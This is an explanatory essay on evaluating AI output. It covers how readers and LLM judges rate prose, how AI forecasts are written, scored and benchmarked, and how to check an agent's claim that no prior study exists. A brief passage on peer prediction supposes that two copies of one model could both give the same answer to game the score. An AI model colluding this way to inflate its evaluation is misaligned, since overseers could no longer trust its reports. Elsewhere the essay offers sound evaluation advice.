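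The same writers also edited the paragraphs, which gives more detail than a score. They received $100 for 25 paragraphs of about 200 words each, which usually took three hours, or $4 and about seven minutes per paragraph. They made 8,035 edits across 1,057 paragraphs. Awkward wording made up 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure 20%, needless exposition 18% and clichés 17%. The museum would get an improved panel and a list of the original's faults. But the number of edits depends on the editor. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. Editing can also miss the largest problem, since an editor could polish every sentence of a panel that describes the wrong part of the painting.

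Asking readers to choose between two texts without knowing their source avoids the problem that some scorers are harsher than others. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon paid trained writers $75 for ten comparisons of excerpts of up to 450 words. Readers still often disagree about which text is better. When Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare legal documents, each lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others only 66% of the time. The preferred text may also not be good enough to use.

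The museum could instead test whether the panel works by asking ten visitors to read it and then point to the part of the canvas that the painter reworked. This takes an afternoon and needs no literary expertise, but it doesn't measure whether visitors enjoyed reading the panel, and they can understand a panel that is false. The sample is also small, so if eight of the ten point to the right place, the share among all visitors could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 94%.

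### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty's largest experiment shows how much the choice of reader can matter. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate the style of 50 acclaimed authors. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions and sample passages. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works.

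The same 28 writers then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, as did 516 college-educated general readers. The writers never judged their own excerpts. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair, choosing the better-written excerpt or the one closer to the author's style.

The paper reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences look more extreme than they are. After fine-tuning, general readers' odds ratio for quality was 5.42, which corresponds to choosing the AI excerpt 70% of the time. The table converts all the ratios to percentages.

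| Readers and question | AI chosen, prompting only | Kappa | AI chosen, fine-tuned | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, quality | 27% | 0.41 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General, quality | 57% | 0.08 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Trained, style | 29% | 0.58 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General, style | 51% | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |

When the AI was only prompted, the two groups gave opposite judgments of quality. A publisher who averaged those judgments would have concluded that the AI and human excerpts were about equally good, which neither group believed.

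The trained readers and the 131 lay judges also gave different reasons for their choices, which Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. The trained readers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and what particular images and sentences contributed to the meaning. The paper's percentages for the trained readers (82.7% for the human text when the AI was only prompted, 62% for the AI text after fine-tuning) are somewhat more extreme but show the same pattern.

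The more the readers in a group agree, the fewer of them a panel needs, which lowers its cost. If we treat kappa as a single reader's reliability, averaging three trained readers (kappa 0.41) gives a reliability of about 0.68, while averaging 19 general readers (kappa 0.08) gives about 0.62. Three trained readers cost $22.50 per comparison, which is cheap for a stable measure of what trained readers like, but it doesn't measure what other readers like.

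The experiment shows that expert preference for human prose isn't fixed, but it tested only imitations of at most 450 words, by models that are now old. The human writers were also imitating somebody else's voice, so the result doesn't show that they would lose with their own stories. When writers later learned from the researchers that they had chosen AI text, many began to doubt their own criteria for good writing.

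### Is there anything to measure?

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes the position that low agreement on creative work reflects real variation between readers rather than careless rating. This is milder than the conclusion some people draw from low agreement, that the quality of prose is only a matter of taste. The general readers fit the milder position, since they hardly agreed about individual pairs but together clearly preferred the AI text on quality, which random choices would not have produced.

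Other evidence suggests that there is something to measure. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2004 study in which raters agreed extremely closely on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) summarises a 2024 study of stories in which experts agreed less. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.41 overall and ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 across the different tests of creativity.

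Readers may agree more about a text's faults than its merits. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked three professional copy-editors to judge whether news articles and short answers were "slop", then highlight the passages that made them so. On average, 64 to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. Agreement on the overall verdict was close to chance, with kappa values of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11 for the three pairs of editors. The researchers suggest that kappa looks low partly because only about a third of the texts were labelled slop, but AC1, which is less sensitive to that imbalance, was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21.

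The contrast is weaker than it looks because nobody corrected the overlap for chance. An editor who highlights half a page will overlap with almost any other editor. Editors can also agree that a phrase is bad but disagree about why. In the 2024 editing study, two writers changed the same phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one because it was a cliché and the other because it was redundant.

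Essay marking slightly supports the idea that agreement depends on shared dislike of obvious faults. In *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (2026), two groups of raters agreed on low-scoring AI essays from one prompting method about as often as on real ones, but on only 29% of that method's essays at score point 4. The fine-tuning experiment suggests otherwise. Clichés partly explained why trained readers disliked the prompted excerpts, and fine-tuning largely removed that effect. If the idea were right, agreement should then have fallen, but kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, although the two sets of pairs were different. So it makes sense to check faults separately, but trained readers' overall preferences can also be informative.

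### Telling readers that a machine wrote it

Readers may also respond to who they think wrote the text. According to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, a man named Ross retyped *Steps*, Jerzy Kosinski's National Book Award-winning novel, and submitted it to publishers under another name in 1975. Houghton Mifflin praised the style but rejected the book because "it doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". We can't tell from one rejection whether the missing name mattered or readers just disagreed about the book, but experiments that vary the author label can separate the two explanations.

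In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident in many styles. Authorship labels shifted preferences towards the text labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models.

*Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect on ratings when readers saw the same short story with different authorship labels. Readers assumed that an AI-labelled story had taken far less time to write, and those who thought it had taken less time enjoyed it less. The study used only two short, uplifting stories, so it doesn't rule out a larger penalty for other kinds of writing. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) cites several studies in which people trusted an author less after learning that AI had helped, even when the text was just as good.

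The museum should therefore hide who wrote a panel when it asks whether the panel is well written. If it plans to tell visitors that AI wrote its panels, it also needs to test them with that notice attached, because visitors will see it.

### Language models as judges of prose

An LLM judge can compare hundreds of drafts for the price of one human opinion, but its preferences can depend on things that have little to do with the quality of the writing, such as length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, when the judges picked a winner between two responses that people had rated equally good, they picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the strongest preference for length compared with humans, while two small models favored long responses slightly less than humans did.

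LLM judges may also mistake length for wordiness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This suggests that people considered more than length.

The order of the texts can also affect an LLM judge's verdict. *PRIMEAPE* had judges compare the overall quality of two responses in both orders. They chose the first response both times in 16.4% of comparisons and the second both times in 5.4%. The human annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) showed no such preference. LLM judges can also give different verdicts on the same input. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three models on one benchmark gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

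AI models' bias toward AI-written prose is harder to correct. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) collected 4,729 human judgments of writing quality and found that leading models of the time agreed with those judgments only slightly more often than chance. The models did worst when comparing human text with AI text, and one chose its own paragraph over a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

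Newer tests still have this problem. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports that a widely used LLM-judged fiction benchmark gave stories by leading models 81 to 84 points, while sets of human stories, including fiction from the *New Yorker*, got 44 to 78. The paper attributes this gap to the benchmark's criteria, which reward fluency and completeness but don't cover tension. AI stories tended to become predictable well before the end, while the professional ones kept their questions open. Still, general readers often prefer AI stories too, so such a judge may reflect their taste fairly well but a literary editor's poorly.

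Some of these biases have simple remedies:

- Order: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdict changes. On *PRIMEAPE*'s figures for overall quality, that would turn about 30% of comparisons into ties.
- Length: the museum can require every draft to be 150 words. Telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length is easier but less certain to work.
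- Hidden bias: *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives judges two identical texts, so that any preference must come from position. Anyone can run this test before trusting a judge.
- Family preference: *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, but also models that work similarly. A judge from another company therefore helps only in part.

Adding judges doesn't remove a bias they share, but training a judge on expert work may help. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained one on writers' edits from 2024, and it matched 74% of the judgments in their collection. When it chose between drafts, nine experienced writers agreed with its choice 66% of the time, and 72% when it rated one draft clearly better.

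Some qualities may be hard to describe to a model in words. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts for a concept and a second model work out the instructions from the labels. This worked well for local patterns, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, but not for concepts such as comic voice, which the researchers expect larger models to struggle with too. Yet people agreed moderately or better on 76% of the concepts that were hard for the models. The museum might therefore use a model to look for repetition and have a human reader judge the tone.

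### Reaching a decision about the panel

The museum can start by looking for faults in the panel. The curator checks the facts, and a copy-editor marks clichés, repetition and any sentence that has to be read twice. They record these faults separately from any score and have them fixed before anyone rates the panel. Otherwise a reader may give a low score because of one clumsy sentence, and the museum will mistake an easily fixed fault for a failure of the whole text.

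Before it collects ratings, the museum should also name the readers who will choose between the drafts. If the panel is for families, parents and children should choose, and the curator shouldn't overrule them because she prefers a more scholarly tone. She still decides whether the facts are right. If the museum can't find enough families, the editor can stand in for them, but the museum should record his choice as a guess about what families would prefer.

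Finally, it should report the individual scores beside the mean. Suppose five readers score two corrected drafts:

| Draft | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| B | 1, 2, 9, 9, 9 | 6 | 4.1 |

Everyone on the panel found draft A acceptable, but nobody found it exciting. For draft B, the museum needs to know who gave the 1 and the 2. If they were the only two parents on the panel, draft B has failed with the readers it was written for. If they were art historians and the three parents gave it a 9, it is probably the better choice. If the parents are split, the museum should ask them why before recruiting more, because another ten parents would make the mean steadier but wouldn't show what half of them disliked.

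## Forecasts and the rules that settle them

Anyone can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, but the delegator usually has to act before then. Suppose a soft-drink company learns that the government will add a refundable deposit to the price of every plastic bottle from January 2028. Before ordering a new bottling line, the owners ask an agent, "Will the regulation hurt us?", and it puts the chance at 70%. They can check the facts behind that answer, such as how deposits affected sales in other countries, but nothing they can look up today will confirm the 70%.

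Owners will learn little even from the outcome. If the regulation turns out to be harmless, the agent may still have been right, since its forecast of a 70% chance of harm left a 30% chance of no harm. A rival agent that forecast a 40% chance of harm looks better, because it gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, but that is only twice the first agent's 30%. Owners who had trusted both agents equally should now favour the rival by two to one, which is far from proof. The right answer to such a question is a probability, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues point out in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), but people only ever see one outcome.

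### From a worry to a question

Nobody can score the agent until the owners say what counts as harm. They need resolution criteria, which fix the rule, source and date in advance. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives an example: asking whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record is better than asking whether 2027 will be especially hot. The owners can define the harm they are worried about in the same way.

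| Step | What the owners decide |
|---|---|
| Event | "Hurt" means that shoppers buy fewer of the company's plastic bottles |
| Threshold | At least 10% fewer, because the new line would then stand idle |
| Source | The figures that a named research firm collects from shop tills |
| Date | Sales in 2028 compared with 2027, as published by 31 March 2029 |
| Edge cases | Later revisions don't count, nor do brands the company buys or sells. If the deposit starts late, the question is void |
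| Lost source | If the research firm stops publishing, use the company's invoices to shops. If those are incomplete, the question is void |

The last step matters because sources sometimes fail. When an expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions, three could not be settled because data was missing. A US government shutdown had stopped one data collection, and in the other two cases the permitted sources didn't publish the required data. Before naming the research firm's report as a source, the owners should therefore open the latest edition and find the figure they plan to use.

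The question still has a loophole. Suppose the company already plans to replace its half-litre bottle with a one-litre bottle. If customers keep drinking the same amount, the number of bottles will fall by half and the answer will be yes. An agent that had read the plan would be right to say 95%, and the owners would learn nothing about the deposit. They can fix the question by counting litres instead of bottles. To find other loopholes, they can imagine a yes in a year when the company did well and a no in a year when it did badly. For example, the company might cut prices to keep selling as many litres, and lose money on each litre.

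### When the precise question is the wrong one

The repaired question is about litres, but the owners care about harm. An agent could consistently give a 70% chance of some harm and a 30% chance of a 10% fall in litres. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, has a similar example. Its author wanted to know whether a project to end respiratory infections would succeed, so he asked an AI forecaster how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It said 7%, but noted that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so nobody may be able to tell whether the rate has halved. Under this rule, a project that cut colds by 40% would count as a failure, though most people would call it a great success.

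A fall in litres sold also wouldn't show that the deposit caused it, since a rainy summer could have the same effect. The owners could ask for two sales forecasts, one if the deposit starts on time and one if the government delays it. But the government might delay it because drinks sales were already falling, and then sales would be low in the case without a deposit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes this point about elections and the economy, where a party may win because times are already bad. It also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones.

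A set of indicator questions reduces the gap. The owners might ask whether:

- litres sold will fall by at least 10%
- they will fall by at least five percentage points more than in a neighbouring country without a deposit
- handling the returned bottles will cost more than two cents a litre
- any of the five largest retailers will stop stocking one of the company's drinks

If sales fall equally in the neighbouring country, the weather is a more likely cause than the deposit. The question about handling costs covers harm that would not show up in a count of litres. The owners should also decide which combination of forecasts would make them cancel the bottling line. Otherwise, they will be tempted to pick the indicator that supports what they already wanted to do.

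### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and anyone can score 0.25 by always answering 50%. Suppose an agent gives 70% to each of ten events and seven of them happen. Its average is 0.21, while an agent that gave each of them 90% would average 0.25. When the true chance of an event is *q*, the average to expect is:

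expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

No forecaster can reduce the second part, which is luck. The first part is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state the probability they believe.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An agent that says 70% ten times and is right seven times is perfectly calibrated, but not necessarily useful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won rather than the predicted 10%, but anyone trying to learn who the next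 pope will be would prefer that forecast. It also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

Both scores are tiny because nearly every cardinal was bound to lose. Someone who always gives 5% to events with a 5% chance averages a Brier score of 0.0475 without any insight into which ones will happen, while someone who always gives 50% to coin tosses averages 0.25. A Brier score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the questions were, and scores can be compared fairly only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

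### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose each event in some class has a 70% chance of happening, and one agent always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 60%. By the formula above, the better agent's expected score is lower by (0.6 − 0.7)², or 0.01. But luck matters far more on any single question. The better agent's score is 0.07 lower than the other's when the event happens and 0.13 higher when it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

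The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. For a difference of 0.01 to be two standard errors from zero, the usual minimum for taking it seriously:

number of questions = (2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 400

With 400 questions, the chance of seeing a difference that large would still be only about 50%, since the observed average could fall on either side of 0.01. About 800 questions would raise the chance to 80%. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions.

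Bosse and colleagues' own experiment shows how slowly the evidence accumulates. They had an AI forecaster research several smaller questions before answering each of 500 main ones, and its average Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the new method scored better in 94.4% of the samples. This is encouraging, but even with 500 questions, the improvement was less than two standard errors.

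The arithmetic also holds only if the questions are independent. The drinks company's four indicators all depend on the same deposit and the same summer, so an agent that misjudges shoppers could get all four wrong. For the same reason, forty questions about the deposit would test an agent less thoroughly than forty independent questions.

### How good AI forecasters are now

The most direct recent comparison of AI with people comes from a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran between January and April 2026. It had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus then formed one team from the professionals and another from ten leading bots, chosen by their results on the other questions.

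The result was −1.25, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number favours the professionals. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a narrow lead for either the professionals or the bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the result had been −20.03 on 93 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

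ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions that are still open. Half the questions in each round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from templates applied to databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In the original paper, *ForecastBench* (2024), superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) did better than the best language models. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Values that high mean that the test found no clear difference, but there may still be one.

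The human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who made them once, in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had an answer by August 2026. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the superforecasters with systems that answered later questions, and warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally discuss questions in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the result. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

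Entrants on ForecastBench can also use other people's forecasts, because each market question comes with a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been shown. After correcting for the number of tests, it found none that demonstrably beat the price, although Cassi and the superforecasters came close. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50 points, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9.

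The drinks company has no market price to give its agent, so it should expect less accuracy than the leaderboard suggests. The size of the gap is unclear, because the baseline models lack the tools and extra research steps that the best entries use.

In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The rankings don't show how close the contest was, and the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company compares such wins to exhibition results.

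The price difference may matter more to the owners than the remaining gap in accuracy. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, an AI company, produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars. But the Cup's questions cover only about four months, and the owners want to know about sales more than a year away.

### How tests of forecasters go wrong

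Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers often test models on past events and try to hide the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the outcomes leak. Suppose someone in 2025 gives a model a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had already died, and the model can infer that it is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered by this kind of reasoning.

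Search engines also leak information about later events, even when they return only old pages, because a present-day engine selects those pages. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

Other faults come from the choice of questions. People who write questions from old news reports tend to ask about things that happened, sometimes in absurd detail. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Live tests avoid this problem but can still draw too heavily on one subject. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions counted, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes questions about chess ratings and podcast rankings.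 Skill at these may not carry over to predicting what shoppers do when bottles cost more.

A leaderboard can also favour gamblers. Before a close election, a forecaster could treat one party's victory as certain and adjust all its other forecasts to match. If that party wins, the forecaster beats everyone who hedged. Among hundreds of forecasters, at least one will probably have guessed right, so the top score tends to exaggerate the winner's skill.

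### Letting AI write and settle the questions

A delegator who wants hundreds of forecasting questions can't easily write them all by hand. Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and other agents filter them, which left 1,499. Experts rated 149 of these, accepting about three quarters and rejecting 8% as too flawed to settle. Some months later, three copies of an agent looked up the outcomes, and another model broke any ties.

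To measure the errors, a human expert settled 100 of the questions independently. The AI resolvers had answered two incorrectly and answered another two that they should have voided. From this sample, the researchers estimate that about 3.9% of the questions were unusable (95% interval 1.1 to 8.4%) and that the resolvers erred about 4.9% of the time (1.6 to 9.8%). Metaculus has voided about 8% of its human-written questions, so the AI-written ones were probably no worse in this respect.

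An error rate of even 5% in resolving questions makes forecasters much harder to compare. If a resolver reverses 5% of outcomes at random, events with a 70% chance appear to happen 68% of the time. The advantage of the agent that forecasts 70% over the agent that forecasts 60% then shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006, and comparing them takes about 1,100 questions instead of 400.

Real errors aren't random either. The resolvers had particular trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The resolvers found no news of it and got the answer wrong, because settling that question requires searching the list itself. A person needed 13 minutes per question on average, so the owners could have AI settle most of their questions and check the obscure ones themselves.

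### Checks before the outcome

The owners can catch some bad forecasts before 2029. Probabilities for related events must be consistent, and anyone can check this without knowing about soft drinks. If the agent gives a 30% chance that sales will fall by at least 10%, it can't give a 35% chance that they will fall by at least 20%, because every fall of at least 20% is also a fall of at least 10%. The chances it gives for a large fall, a large rise and everything in between must also add up to 100%.

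AI forecasters often break these rules when they answer each question separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to revise the forecasts of a GPT-5.1 system. The small model read the system's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions together. On 1,587 test questions, its revisions reduced violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138.

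Consistency alone helped much less. When the researchers only made the numbers consistent, every violation disappeared, but the Brier score improved by just 2.8%. A language model without the special training also removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. A consistent agent can still be badly wrong. If the true chance of a fall in sales is 80%, an agent that gives 10% to a fall and 90% to no fall breaks none of these rules.

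Inconsistency is still a useful warning. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures it partly by the profit a bettor could make from it. If an agent gives a 60% chance that sales will fall and a 60% chance that they won't, someone can sell it a bet on each outcome for 60 cents, pay out one dollar on whichever wins, and keep 20 cents. Across a range of forecasters, some of these checks correlated strongly with the Brier score. An agent that sees the related questions together can adjust its numbers until they match, so the owners should ask them in separate conversations.

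They can also ask about earlier events that could affect the outcome. Suppose the ministry will set the size of the deposit in June 2027. The agent gives a 40% chance that the deposit will exceed 20 cents. It puts the chance of a 10% fall in sales at 55% if the deposit exceeds 20 cents and at 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance must be 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 20% = 34%, so the agent needs to explain why it gave 30% before.

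Giving these figures also commits the agent to updating its forecast. If the ministry announces a deposit of 25 cents, it should rise to about 55% unless other news justifies a different number. Without that commitment, the agent could leave its forecast at 30% and explain afterwards why the announcement didn't matter.

The owners can score short-dated questions in months instead of years, but these questions may test a different skill. An agent can be good at predicting when ministries will act but still be poor at predicting what shoppers will do. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution had announced a plan and the question was whether it would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. An agent could do well on such questions by always predicting delay.

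### Questions that nobody can ever settle

If the deposit goes ahead, nobody will see what sales would have been without it. Researchers have devised ways to score answers to questions like this by comparing each answer with other people's.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described one of them, peer prediction, in 2005. The organiser uses one respondent's report to predict another's, and scores the first respondent on how good that prediction is. Suppose two agents each report whether the deposit had a large or a small effect. From similar questions, the organiser knows that when one agent honestly reports "large", the other also reports "large" 80% of the time, and when one honestly reports "small", the other reports "large" 30% of the time. If the other agent is honest, a false report makes the organiser's prediction worse, so an agent scores better on average by reporting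 honestly. The honest agent's average Brier score is 0.16 when it reports "large" and 0.21 when it reports "small".

But if both agents say "large" whatever they find, the organiser's 80% prediction always comes true and each scores 0.04. People would have to coordinate to do this, but two copies of one model might do it because they have the same habit.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is meant for larger groups. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points when it is more common than the group predicted:

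information score = log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If 40% of respondents say the deposit hurt sales and the group predicted only 25%, each respondent who gave that answer earns log(1.6), or 0.47. The group expected 75% to give the other answer but only 60% did, so each of those respondents loses 0.22. Respondents also earn points for accurately predicting the percentage who give each answer. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Those who hold an opinion then expect it to be more common than other people do, so they can expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted. Prelec's proof assumes many respondents who start from the same background beliefs.

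The formula doesn't account for why an answer is surprisingly common. If 40% of the agents relied on the same mistaken article, and the rest didn't expect so many to believe it, the mistake would earn the highest score. If every agent made the mistake and expected the others to make it too, the score would be zero, so the scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, uses two groups of skilled forecasters who don't communicate. Members of each group try to predict the other group's median forecast. Since both groups can see the same evidence, they are likely to converge on the best reading of it. However, a forecaster who notices something the others miss loses points for using it in a forecast.

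According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Reciprocal scoring, which measures how far an answer is from the group's forecast, would have given someone who answered 60% a Brier penalty of 0.30 (0.55 squared) and someone who repeated the group's 5% no penalty.

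All three methods depend on the respondents not all making the same mistake. The drinks company would probably learn more from two managers who had sold bottled drinks in another country when a deposit scheme began there than from ten more copies of its agent.

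## Checking a claim that no evidence or precedent exists

Suppose a hospital plans to spend $60,000 on a study of how a blood thinner interacts with a new migraine drug. It first asks an agent whether anyone has already done such a study, and the agent reports that no one has. Finding one overlooked study would prove the agent wrong, but the hospital can't confirm the agent's answer with any single document. Even a recent review article that says "no study has examined this combination" shows only that its authors looked and didn't find one.

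The agent has collected documents for the hospital, and none of them is the study. How strongly this suggests that the study doesn't exist depends on where the documents came from. The study could be the 21st result of a keyword search if the agent collected only the first 20, but its absence from a regulator's complete register of every study of either drug would show that it doesn't exist.

### When finding nothing justifies a "no"

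Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give a formal condition. Let S(q) be everything the question asks about and S(E) everything the evidence claims to cover. If the item doesn't appear in the evidence, then:

"no" is justified only if the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

The second part means that the evidence covers the question's whole scope. In their example, the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The table shows three descriptions of the same list of titles that doesn't contain the phrase.

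| Where the titles come from | Complete? | Drawn from every track? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search across all tracks | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official index of the main track | Yes | No | Unknown |

The hospital's agent would make the main-track mistake if it read every relevant entry in an English-language database and then answered a question about studies in any language.

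To test whether language models make this distinction, the researchers wrote 2,500 matched pairs of cases about subjects such as student records, grant rules and lists of drug contraindications. Both cases in a pair have the same question and facts, and the item is missing from both. Only the coverage differs, so the right answer is "no" in one case and "unknown" in the other. A model that always gives the same answer gets half the cases right but never a whole pair.

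The three models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, were all small. With a plain prompt, they answered "no" in 37 to 76% of the cases where the evidence didn't justify that answer. The table compares these rates with those for a prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Wrong "no", plain prompt | Wrong "unknown", plain prompt | Wrong "no", rule and reasoning | Wrong "unknown", rule and reasoning |
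|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Better prompts helped, but some mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. When Qwen was given the rule and then had to check its own answer, its wrong "no" answers fell to 8.8%, but its wrong "unknown" answers rose to 42.3%.

The models did worst when only the type of source showed that a list was partial. Across the main prompts, they recognised at most 28% of these lists as partial, although they judged at least 82% of the matching complete lists correctly. An agent's own search results are often this kind of source, because a page of results rarely includes a warning that it is incomplete.

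The results were similar with real documents. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models answered "unknown" at least 94% of the time when given the full index of only one of two conference collections. When given some of the titles from both, Qwen answered "unknown" 67% of the time, Claude Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

Larger models may do much better, so the hospital can't use these error rates to estimate how often its own agent is wrong. But the experiment suggests where to look for the mistake. In one version, the models had to state the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before answering. When they got the answer wrong, the first error was most often in the description of the coverage. The hospital can ask its agent for the same two statements and check the one about coverage against each database's description of its contents.

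### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom began to catalogue on a website in 2023. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" on the site roughly means that at least one mathematician searched online for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems that already had solutions in the literature.

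That December, the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems the site still marked as open. The agent checked its own answers, and mathematicians then examined the ones that passed.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 |
| Answers that passed the agent's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly grade as right or wrong | 200 |
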